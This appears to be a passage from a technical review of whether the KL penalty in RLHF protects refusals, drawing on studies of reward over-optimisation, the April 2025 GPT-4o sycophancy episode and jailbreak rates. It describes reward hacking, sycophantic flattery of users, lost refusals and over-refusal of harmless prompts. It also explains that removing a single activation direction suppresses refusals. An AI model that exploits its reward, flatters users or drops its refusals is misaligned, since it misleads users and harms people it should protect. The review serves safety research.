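Korbak and colleagues distinguish two problems: choosing the wrong target policy and failing to reach the right one. A developer whose model has stopped refusing needs to know which problem occurred, because the KL penalty helps much more in some cases than in others.

**The reward disfavours refusals.** Here the target itself contains fewer refusals, as in the robbery example. The size of the gap in that example is not far-fetched. In the LMArena votes that Movva and colleagues analysed, refusing changed the win rate by −31 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.64 in favour of answering, enough to bring a 95% refusal rate down to 44% at $\beta = 0.2$. (The votes mix harmful and harmless prompts, so the gap on harmful ones could differ.)

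A reward for verifiable tasks can create the same problem by accident. A program that runs submitted code and checks the result usually gives a refusal 0 and a working solution 1. If some of the coding tasks are requests for malicious software, the reward gap on those tasks is as large as in the table.

When the reward scores compliance above refusal, the KL penalty limits how far training can lower the refusal rate on the training prompts. The limit depends on $\beta$ and on how firmly the reference policy refuses. The penalty doesn't change which response the reward favours, so training still pushes the policy away from refusing. Correcting the reward removes that push and makes a low $\beta$ much less dangerous.

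**The reward is silent about refusals.** If a refusal and a harmful answer receive the same score, the term $g/\beta$ is zero and the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's refusal rate at every positive $\beta$. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, extend this idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They assume that a response follows one of a finite number of token paths, and that each path $z$ has a fixed probability $s(z)$ of being safe and $q(z)$ of completing the task. Their bound on the change in safety for one prompt is

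$$|\Delta s| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{q/\beta},$$

with the covariance and average taken under the reference policy. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and the optimal policy is exactly as safe as the reference. Giving zero reward outside the target task would achieve this. If refusing always means failing the task, the two are not independent. For the robbery prompt at $\beta = 0.2$, the formula gives the full drop of 84 points.

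Cho and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound that doesn't require independence. The bound is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the optimal and reference policies, another measure of the distance between distributions, which grows quickly when an unlikely response becomes common. For the robbery prompt at $\beta = 1$, the bound is 35 points, while the actual change is 7.5. At $\beta = 0.2$ the bound exceeds 100 points, so it is no longer informative.

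When the reward scores all responses to a harmful prompt equally, the KL penalty can be very effective at preserving the reference policy's refusal behaviour. Without the penalty, every refusal rate on that prompt is equally good, and nothing in the objective corrects a drift. Any positive $\beta$ makes the reference policy's behaviour the unique optimum, so training pulls the policy back towards it, but only if the batch includes harmful prompts.

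Real training may still miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the target exactly and $\beta$ is small, training tends to concentrate the model on a few responses that earn full reward and to lose the starting model's variety. If a refusal and general remarks about bank security both earned full reward, the trained model might keep only one of them.

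**Updates on other prompts have side effects.** The formula assumes that the policy can choose a separate response distribution for each prompt. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) points out that a real language model isn't so flexible, because the same parameters shape its responses to many prompts. An update that makes coding answers more direct could make the model less likely to refuse a request for a robbery plan, even if training never used a reward to compare refusing that request with complying.

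*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes work that found, in each model studied, a single direction in the model's internal activity that strongly mediates refusal. Removing this direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless prompts. An update unrelated to refusal that shifted this direction could change refusals on many subjects at once.

Latif and colleagues report results from the Olmo 3 models that fit this explanation. They tested versions trained with reinforcement learning on one kind of task directly after pretraining. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, the benchmark of unsafe requests. That rate fell to 25.7% after reinforcement learning on code and to 35.1% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On another benchmark, AILuminate, mathematics training raised the rate from 35.4% to 39.2%. The unsafe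 rate fell in two of these comparisons and rose in the third, even though rewards for correct code or mathematics don't depend on how a model handles harmful requests.

These pretrained models had not yet learned refusals through post-training, so the figures don't measure how far side effects can undo that training. The versions also differ in training data, not just reward. The fully post-trained Olmo 3 instruct model is closer to the case of interest. Its unsafe rate on AILuminate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% at the end of training, but both DPO and reinforcement learning came between those measurements, and any of the three causes could have contributed.

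The KL penalty directly limits side effects only on prompts in the training batch. It may help on other prompts by keeping the weights closer to their starting values, but the Fisher calculation shows why that protection is unreliable. Adding harmful prompts to the batch lets the penalty measure the damage to refusals, even if the reward gives all responses to those prompts the same score.

A developer can separate the causes by using the training reward to score refusals and harmful answers to the same prompts. If the harmful answers score clearly higher, the reward is probably the cause. If the scores are equal, or the training set had no harmful prompts, side effects of training are more likely.

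### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

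*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on good responses, then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they reduced the weight of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had said that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

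The arithmetic for refusals shows how this could happen even if no signal strongly rewards flattery. Suppose the reference policy gives a candid answer half the time and a flattering one otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If the primary reward scores candour 1 point higher than flattery, the optimal policy is candid 99% of the time. Adding a signal that scores flattery 0.8 points higher cuts the gap to 0.2 and the rate of candid answers to 73%. If the new signal scores flattery 1.2 points higher instead, the rate drops to 27%. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published its reward values.

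OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. Thumbs ratings could weaken refusals in the same way, since users often dislike being refused, though the account contains no report of this happening.

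The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that adding a reward signal can weaken a behaviour that another signal had maintained. But this evidence comes from OpenAI's early assessment, and no published experiment removes the changes one at a time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, says that much less is known about how the sycophancy arose than about the decision to release the model, and that OpenAI did not commit to stop using binary user feedback as a reward.

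The episode shows very little about the KL penalty. OpenAI's account doesn't mention one, so readers can't tell whether the company used it, how strong it was or which model served as the reference. If there was a penalty, it didn't prevent the change. It could have been weak, or it could have been strong but tied to a reference policy that was already sycophantic. Raising $\beta$ might have helped if the penalty was weak and the reference policy was candid. But if the reference policy was more sycophantic than a model trained on the reward alone would be, raising $\beta$ would have made the model more sycophantic.

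## Evidence on whether the KL penalty protects safety behaviour

We can't tell from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update whether a KL penalty protects refusals. Experiments that vary the penalty could show this, but most measure the quality of summaries or ordinary chat answers, and few count refusals. They can still show whether the penalty stops a policy from exploiting a flawed reward, which is one way a model loses refusals.

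### A coefficient close to zero

In Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants, the KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001 and barely reduced the reward. The models still learned to refuse, and at one stage they refused far too readily. When the reward favours refusals, models evidently don't need a strong KL penalty to learn them.

The same researchers tested how far their policies exploited the reward model. They split the comparison data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then used reinforcement learning to train policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the reward models from one half, and scored them with the reward models from the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but the held-out score always fell below the training score later, so the weak KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. The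 gap opened sooner with small reward models than with large ones.

The test can miss faults that both halves of the dataset share. If crowdworkers preferred evasive answers throughout, both reward models would reward evasion, and a policy that refused every sensitive request would score well on both.

### Gold reward at each distance from the start

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation more precisely by replacing the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the policy's scores from both reward models as it moved away from its starting point.

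The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward gained through reinforcement learning fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the fit was $d(a - bd)$. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$. In terms of KL divergence, that second point is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as far out as the peak. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 20 nats and is back where it started at 148.

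All of these runs had a penalty of zero. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty for a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At every coefficient, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping it earlier would have done. At a given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. One plausible reason is that the penalty favours changes that raise the proxy score most for the distance moved, including changes that the proxy scores wrongly.

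Gao and colleagues saw signs that this result was sensitive to training settings. PPO itself limits how fast the policy changes from one update to the next, and they couldn't explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

The finding that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping concerns general quality. The prompts covered a broad range of instructions, so the average gold score would hardly change if a policy stopped refusing on 1% of them. The two methods may not be equivalent for refusals. When a refusal and a harmful answer get the same reward, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, whereas early stopping only leaves it less time to drift.

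The experiments also show that a KL limit set for one method is hard to apply to another. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats from the original policy, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement.

### Over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these curves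 well, with the win rate in place of the gold reward.

Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as the divergence grew. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same setting and deteriorated less. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was a good indicator of which model wrote better summaries.

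In these experiments $\beta$ clearly affected the final divergence, whereas in *Suan* changing $\beta$ in DPO did not predictably limit drift. The difference may come from the data. Two summaries of the same post resemble most other summaries of it, while a refusal and a harmful answer leave many other kinds of response uncovered.

The more tightly the KL constraint held a model to its reference model, the more its implicit reward followed response length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity or a tight KL constraint rely more on simple features. A stock apology is also a simple feature, so a strong constraint might encourage blanket refusal, but their experiments were on summarization and did not test this.

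### How much drift the preference data can support

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the right amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and an average divergence of at most $K$ nats, they prove that no policy can gain more than

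$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further drift can't raise this limit and may only exploit the proxy's errors.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The best gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons $M$ went from 600 to 300,000, though for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted about equally well. In either case, adding data helps slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons only raise $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, which about doubles the justified drift.

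This could matter for refusals, because safety comparisons are usually a small part of the dataset. If 3,000 of 300,000 comparisons concerned harmful requests and the law held for them separately, they would support about 8 nats of drift, against 12.6 for the whole dataset. A KL coefficient chosen for general quality would then be too low for refusals. Aouad and colleagues did not test such a split. They also did not train any policies. They selected or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model, so their law does not cover the side effects of updating shared weights.

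### Reward errors with heavy tails

The proof by Kwa and colleagues that heavy-tailed reward errors can defeat the KL penalty treats the learned reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. Formally, the chance that a heavy-tailed error exceeds some level $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of $t$. The proof raises the probability of responses whose error exceeds $t$, and for a rare event this costs approximately

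$$p\log\frac{p}{q}$$

nats, where $q$ is the old probability and $p$ the new one.

Suppose a policy gains 10 points of reward from error alone by making errors above $t$ occur with probability $10/t$. If their original probability was $t^{-3}$, which is a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15 nats for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0003 nats for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If it was $e^{-t}$, the divergence stays close to 10 nats however large $t$ gets, so the penalty works as intended.

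This failure can occur whether or not the error is independent of the true value. The theory's reassuring result assumes that error and value are independent and both light-tailed, and that true value has no upper limit. The optimal policy's true value then grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero, so a developer would want as little penalty as possible.

The fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues found shows that real reward models violate at least one of the conditions. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence condition fails, since the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality but makes large errors only on mediocre responses. Selecting for a very high score then selects mediocre responses that the proxy has greatly overrated.

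The heavy-tailed failure cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as with the safety scores between 0 and 1 used for safe completions, although clipping an unbounded reward can introduce other errors. The LessWrong post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* suggests capping how much the odds of any one action can grow. Such a cap would suit refusals. For example, if the reference policy gives the robbery plan 5% of the time, a cap of 2 on the odds ratio ensures that the trained policy gives it less than 10% of the time, whatever the reward.

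But a model can lose its refusals without any heavy tail. In the robbery prompt calculation, a reward gap of one point was enough. The theorem limits what the penalty can guarantee, but ordinary errors in the reward remain the more likely threat.

### The case for a brake

Training on an ordinary learned reward without a KL penalty can leave a model much worse than it was before. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, PPO produced summaries that a judge model preferred to human ones 40.2% of the time, at a divergence of 9.2 nats. Without the penalty, the divergence reached 192.6 nats and the judge preferred the model's summaries only 7.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the SFT model it started from.

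This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because they compared policies at the same distance, whereas the two policies here ended up at very different distances. Stopping the unpenalised run near its peak would have required measuring true quality during training, since the proxy score doesn't show when true quality starts to fall. With the penalty, the run settles earlier even without those measurements. This is an advantage for refusals, which many developers don't measure during training.

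One comparison comes closer to safety. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, tested their own method, which penalises a change in the model's final layer, against several others. GPT-4 compared the responses of models based on Llama 3 8B to prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data:

| Opponent of the new method | New method won | Tie | New method lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
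| SFT model | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 46% | 33% | 21% |

PPO with the KL penalty was the hardest of the three models to beat, followed by the SFT model and then plain PPO. With Llama 2, PPO with the penalty was again harder to beat than plain PPO. This suggests that the penalty improved responses to harmful prompts, but Miao and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two PPO versions or a refusal rate. They also count excessive caution as reward exploitation, so the penalised model may have done better because it refused more sensibly or simply because it refused less.

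### Verifiable rewards and safety

The most optimistic study of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is by Cho and colleagues, published in November 2025. They predicted that training doesn't change safety when safety is independent of task success, and tested this by comparing Qwen 2.5 models before and after training on mathematics or code. They gave the models 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, covering hate speech, controversial subjects, physical danger and other harms, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

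Across six models trained with verifiable rewards, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. In two models that other groups had trained by SFT on worked reasoning, it rose by 24.7 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning while maintaining safety.

The average conceals a split between the models. The table combines the published rates for the five collections, weighted by their number of prompts.

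| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
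| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The entire improvement comes from the two runs that started from a mathematics model, which answered most harmful prompts harmfully to begin with. The other four models became slightly worse. Three of them started from an instruction-tuned model and so had trained refusals to lose, and their harmful answers rose by 2.3 points on average. Almost all of the rise for the 32-billion-parameter model came from the largest collection, where harmful answers went from 9.9% to 15.7% of 1,000 prompts. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain a change that large. Training with verifiable rewards did much less harm than SFT on reasoning examples, but the results don't support the claim that safety stayed intact.

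They also provide little evidence about the KL penalty. In their own runs, Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. A penalty this small barely restrains the policy, as the earlier arithmetic for 0.001 showed. The training recipe also included early stopping, which could account for some of the stability. The researchers report no run without the penalty and no comparison of coefficients.

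The training prompts were mathematics problems, so the KL penalty was never computed on a harmful request. The rise in the 32-billion-parameter model happened with the penalty on.

### Reasoning recipes without the penalty

Some developers of reasoning models leave out the KL penalty because it slows learning. One example is *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write fast code for graphics processors. When long runs became unstable and the model began to produce repetitive nonsense, the developers tried a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but the reward stopped improving. They removed the penalty and limited the size of each gradient update instead, which kept training stable.

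The comparison covers reward and stability, and it can't show whether the penalty would have saved any refusals. Even if a model trained this way gave more unsafe answers than before, the missing penalty would be only one suspect. Recipes of this kind often train on nothing but task prompts, so they lack safety data too. The two omissions have different effects:

| | Harmful prompts in the batch | No harmful prompts in the batch |
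|---|---|---|
| With a penalty | The reward can correct lost refusals, and the penalty charges for them | The penalty limits drift on task prompts only |
| Without a penalty | Only the reward can correct lost refusals | Nothing in the objective concerns refusals |

The full safety recipe (top left of the table) and the bare reasoning recipe (bottom right) differ in both the KL penalty and the harmful prompts, so a developer who compares them can't tell which difference mattered. Restoring the penalty alone would move the bare recipe only to the top right. Adding harmful prompts with a suitable reward would probably help more, because training would then reinforce refusals.

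### Repairing the reward instead

If the KL penalty only protects against errors in the reward model, a developer could try to fix those errors. The Anthropic researchers did this by collecting new comparisons from their latest policies and retraining the reward model, which gave it examples in the high-scoring range where it had been least reliable. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture that included the new comparisons.

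Xu and colleagues repair the reward model without new labels, by making it *pessimistic*. They draw 64 responses from the SFT model and let the reward model pick its favourite. Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$\big(\text{score of its favourites} - \text{score of reference responses}\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}.$$

The term in brackets lowers the reward of any response that the reward model scores much higher than the reference responses. The last term, the ordinary loss on the preference pairs with a weight $\lambda$, raises the reward again if the labels justify the high score. After many rounds, the high scores that remain are the ones the data supports.

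With this reward, PPO's win rate against human summaries was higher without a KL penalty (40.8%) than with one (36.0%), even though the unpenalised policy had moved 114 nats from the reference. A large divergence is therefore not harmful in itself. The 40.8% was only slightly above the 40.2% achieved with an ordinary reward and a penalty, so on this task the repaired reward mostly just removed the need for the penalty.

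Too much pessimism about the reward can also hurt performance. Wang and colleagues, whose work on Wasserstein robust optimisation also dispenses with an explicit KL penalty, compared several methods by the highest gold reward each reached. Optimising for the worst plausible reward scored 0.79, below ordinary PPO at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27. Their own method, which minimises the worst plausible *regret* relative to the best policy in hindsight, reached 1.43. It spreads probability over several promising responses, and comes closer to treating all responses alike as the assumed uncertainty in the reward grows. This makes sense for summaries, but on the robbery prompt it could mean that the model sometimes gives the plan.

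*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but treats all directions alike. It proposes a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. In a summarisation test, this method reached a higher peak gold reward than the KL penalty did at any coefficient the researchers tried.

All these repairs assume that the labels are right and that the reward model generalises badly from them. Refusals can also fail because the labels themselves are wrong. If labellers preferred harmful help, as many LMArena voters did, a pessimistic reward model has to keep that preference to fit the data. Correcting it would require changing the labels or adding a separate safety reward.

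### Experiments that measure safety directly

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a rare sweep of $\beta$ that measures safety. They noticed that chat models generate refusals with more certainty than harmful answers, so they used certainty, measured as low average entropy per token, as the reward. They trained with GRPO on 15,000 unlabelled prompts. The table shows how often 20 kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B.

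| KL coefficient | Successful jailbreaks | General ability |
|---|---:|---|
| Before training | 15.7% | – |
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | Fell by 5.6 points in reasoning and 3.7 in coding |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | Maintained |
| 0.005 | 1.7% | Best of the settings |
| 0.01 | 6.4% | – |

The model trained with the strongest penalty was about twenty times as vulnerable as the one trained with the weakest. This matches the formula for the optimal policy when the reward favours refusing and the reference policy refuses too little. Here the penalty protected the model's usefulness rather than its safety. With prolonged training, the models also began to refuse some harmless questions, and Shen and colleagues suggest a suitable penalty or early stopping as a remedy.

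Other results also indicate that a penalty can hinder safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied $\beta$ during a safety stage, within a range that preserved helpfulness. The policies that had moved further from the reference kept a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) found that a very strong penalty created a trade-off between the penalised reward and making bad outputs rarer, while weaker penalties had little effect.

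The size of the drift is also a poor predictor of how safely a model behaves. In *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a model trained with a separate constraint on each example gave harmless responses 96.6% of the time at a divergence of 0.15. A competing setting produced a divergence of 2.69, but the model gave harmless responses 78.6% of the time and did much worse on ordinary instructions.

None of these experiments tests a reward that pushes against refusals, which is when refusals most need protection. Two side experiments by Shen and colleagues come nearest. When they gave random rewards, unrelated to refusals, the share of jailbreaks that Llama blocked hardly changed, going from 84.3% to 85.2%. When they reversed the reward so that uncertain answers scored higher, Llama's share fell to 72.1%, and a small Qwen model's fell from 84.7% to 76.3%. If these runs kept the usual KL coefficient, the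 penalty did not stop the reversed reward from reducing safety. But general ability declined as well, and without a run with the coefficient set to zero, we can't tell how much larger the drop in safety would have been without the penalty.

The direct evidence that a KL penalty preserves refusals is therefore weak. The sweep that measured safety most clearly found the reverse, but its reward already favoured refusing. The studies that support the penalty measured general quality or GPT-4's preferences. A better test would start with a model that refuses about 95% of harmful prompts and train it with a reward that slightly favours answering them. It would sweep $\beta$ from zero upwards, with and without harmful prompts in the batch, and compare each penalised model with an unpenalised one whose training was stopped early at the same task reward. Counting refusals of harmful prompts and of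 their harmless look-alikes would show whether the penalty has any effect beyond that of early stopping.

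## Setting the penalty and checking the trained model

Experiments haven't settled whether the KL penalty protects refusals, but a developer running RLHF still has to choose a reference policy and a β. The formula for the optimal policy shows the effect of each choice if training reached its optimum. Real training stops short of that, so the developer also has to measure what the trained model does.

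### A reference that refuses, or one that only helps

The reference is usually the model that enters reinforcement learning, so choosing it mostly means deciding whether SFT should teach refusals. Write $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ for the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the reference refuses a harmful prompt at rate $p_0$ and the developer wants rate $p$, the reward must score refusing above complying by

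$$m = \beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(p) - \operatorname{logit}(p_0)\big].$$

A reference trained only to help might refuse the robbery prompt 20% of the time. Raising that to 99% takes a margin of 0.6 points at $\beta = 0.1$ and 6 points at $\beta = 1$. If the reference already refuses 95% of the time, margins of 0.17 and 1.7 are enough. A strong penalty therefore suits a reference that already refuses, but it works against the safety reward when the reference doesn't.

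*Safe RLHF* began with Alpaca-7B, a model trained only to follow instructions, as the reference. The researchers chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompt, so annotators could compare them. That is a good reason to collect preference pairs from such a model, but a developer can still use a safer one as the reference.

The KL penalty also preserves over-refusal. If the reference model refuses 40% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the reward has to overcome the penalty to correct that, so it is worth testing the reference on both kinds of prompt before freezing it.

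### Choosing β

The same arithmetic gives a minimum β when the reward favours harmful answers. If the gap is $g$ and the refusal rate must stay above $p$, then

$$\beta \ge \frac{g}{\operatorname{logit}(p_0) - \operatorname{logit}(p)}.$$

If the reference model refuses 99.9% of the time and the trained model must refuse at least 99% of the time, a reward gap of 1 requires a β of at least 0.43, and a gap of 0.1 requires at least 0.043. A developer can estimate the gap with the training reward, using the highest-scoring harmful answers rather than the average one. If the resulting β is too large for the model to learn anything else, the developer needs to correct the reward.

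Published values vary by a factor of 1,000:

| Training | β |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 assistants, PPO | 0.001 |
| Llama 2, PPO | 0.01 (smaller models), 0.005 (larger) |
| *Safe RLHF*, PPO | 0.1 in all three rounds |
| Latif and colleagues, GRPO | 0.04 |
| Cho and colleagues, verifiable rewards | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| *Olmo 3*, a variant of GRPO | No penalty |

We can't rank the recipes by strictness from these numbers, because their rewards have different scales. Latif and colleagues used a reward between 0 and 1, so with $\beta = 0.04$ it can shift the log-odds by at most 25. *Safe RLHF* applies half of its penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$, so the penalty on the weighted average of reward and cost has a coefficient of 0.05, half the published figure.

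DPO's β values are just as easy to misread, because some implementations average the log-ratios over a response's tokens, while the original loss adds them up. With averaging, a β of 5 on a 300-token response has the same effect as a β of about 0.017 in the original loss. Many of the experiments described earlier used 0.1, while *WildTrace* (2026), which retrained the Olmo 3 7B Instruct model from its SFT version, used 5, but that does not necessarily make its penalty fifty times stricter.

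### Prompts that the penalty covers

A KL penalty averaged over the batch can miss a large change on rare prompts, and it doesn't cover prompts missing from the batch. The batch therefore needs harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, in the form users will send them. If users can remove the system prompt, some training prompts should omit it too. Logging the KL divergence separately for each group of prompts shows changes that the overall average would hide.

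Some recipes would unintentionally filter out these prompts. *Olmo 3* discards any group of responses that all earned the same reward, since the group provides no learning signal, and draws new prompts to fill the batch. For the 7B reasoning model, it also removes prompts that the starting model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. Both filters make sense for mathematics. But if they were applied to harmful prompts with a reward for refusing, they would remove the prompts that the model refuses most reliably, and no KL penalty would apply to those refusals. Safety prompts should be exempt from such filters.

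A developer can also measure drift on prompts outside the batch. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares a model before and after DPO on a fixed set of held-out responses. At each position, it approximates the divergence between the two versions using each version's 32 most likely tokens. Running the same calculation on a few hundred harmful prompts at every checkpoint would take little compute. The result is only a relative measure, because it ignores the rest of the vocabulary and uses fixed text instead of the policy's own responses.

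### Resetting the reference

When training runs in several rounds, the developer can keep the original reference or replace it with the model from the previous round. Suppose the original reference refuses the robbery prompt 99.9% of the time, the reward is 0.5 higher for the plan than for a refusal, and β is 0.2. Each round with a new reference subtracts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 from the log-odds of refusing. The optimal refusal rate falls to 98.8% after one round, 87% after two and 36% after three. With the original reference, it stays at 98.8% however many rounds there are.

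The divergence from the latest reference understates the damage. In the third round, the divergence on this prompt is about 0.7 nats from the latest reference but 3.8 nats from the original model.

Resets also help when the reward favours refusing, because each round can build on the one before. *Safe RLHF* reset the reference after every round while its models were becoming safer. A sensible rule is to reset only after the new model has passed tests for both unsafe answers and over-refusal, and to keep reporting drift from the original model.

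### The first few tokens

The KL penalty applies to every token of a response, but a lost refusal may show up only in the opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared safety-trained chat models with their pretrained base models. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

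The first few words of a refusal account for much of a model's safety behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. Its pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but when researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal for it to continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Qi and colleagues explain that RLHF tends to change little beyond these opening words because a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever samples what would follow a harmful opening, so the reward cannot correct it.

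This concentration can make a large change in refusals easy to miss on a chart of average KL per token. In the earlier example, a fall in refusals from 95% to 5% produced 2.65 nats of divergence. If that change happened entirely at the first token, the average over a 300-token response would be less than 0.009 nats per token. Plotting the divergence by position would show a spike at the start.

Qi and colleagues also tried making the constraint stronger where refusals begin. They fine-tuned chat models on new tasks with the loss

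$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss starts out like ordinary SFT, but the push on each token weakens as the token becomes more likely than it was under the reference. Once a token is 2.7 times as likely, the push has fallen to 24% of its starting strength with $\beta_t = 2$, and only to 95% with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

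The table shows how often the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on three harmless datasets. *Warm-up* means raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

| Fine-tuning | Summaries | Database queries | Maths | Maths accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 41.7% |
| Ordinary SFT with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 41.6% |
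| Constraint without warm-up | 23.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 37.2% |
| Constraint with warm-up | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 37.4% |
| $\beta_t = 2$ at every position | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

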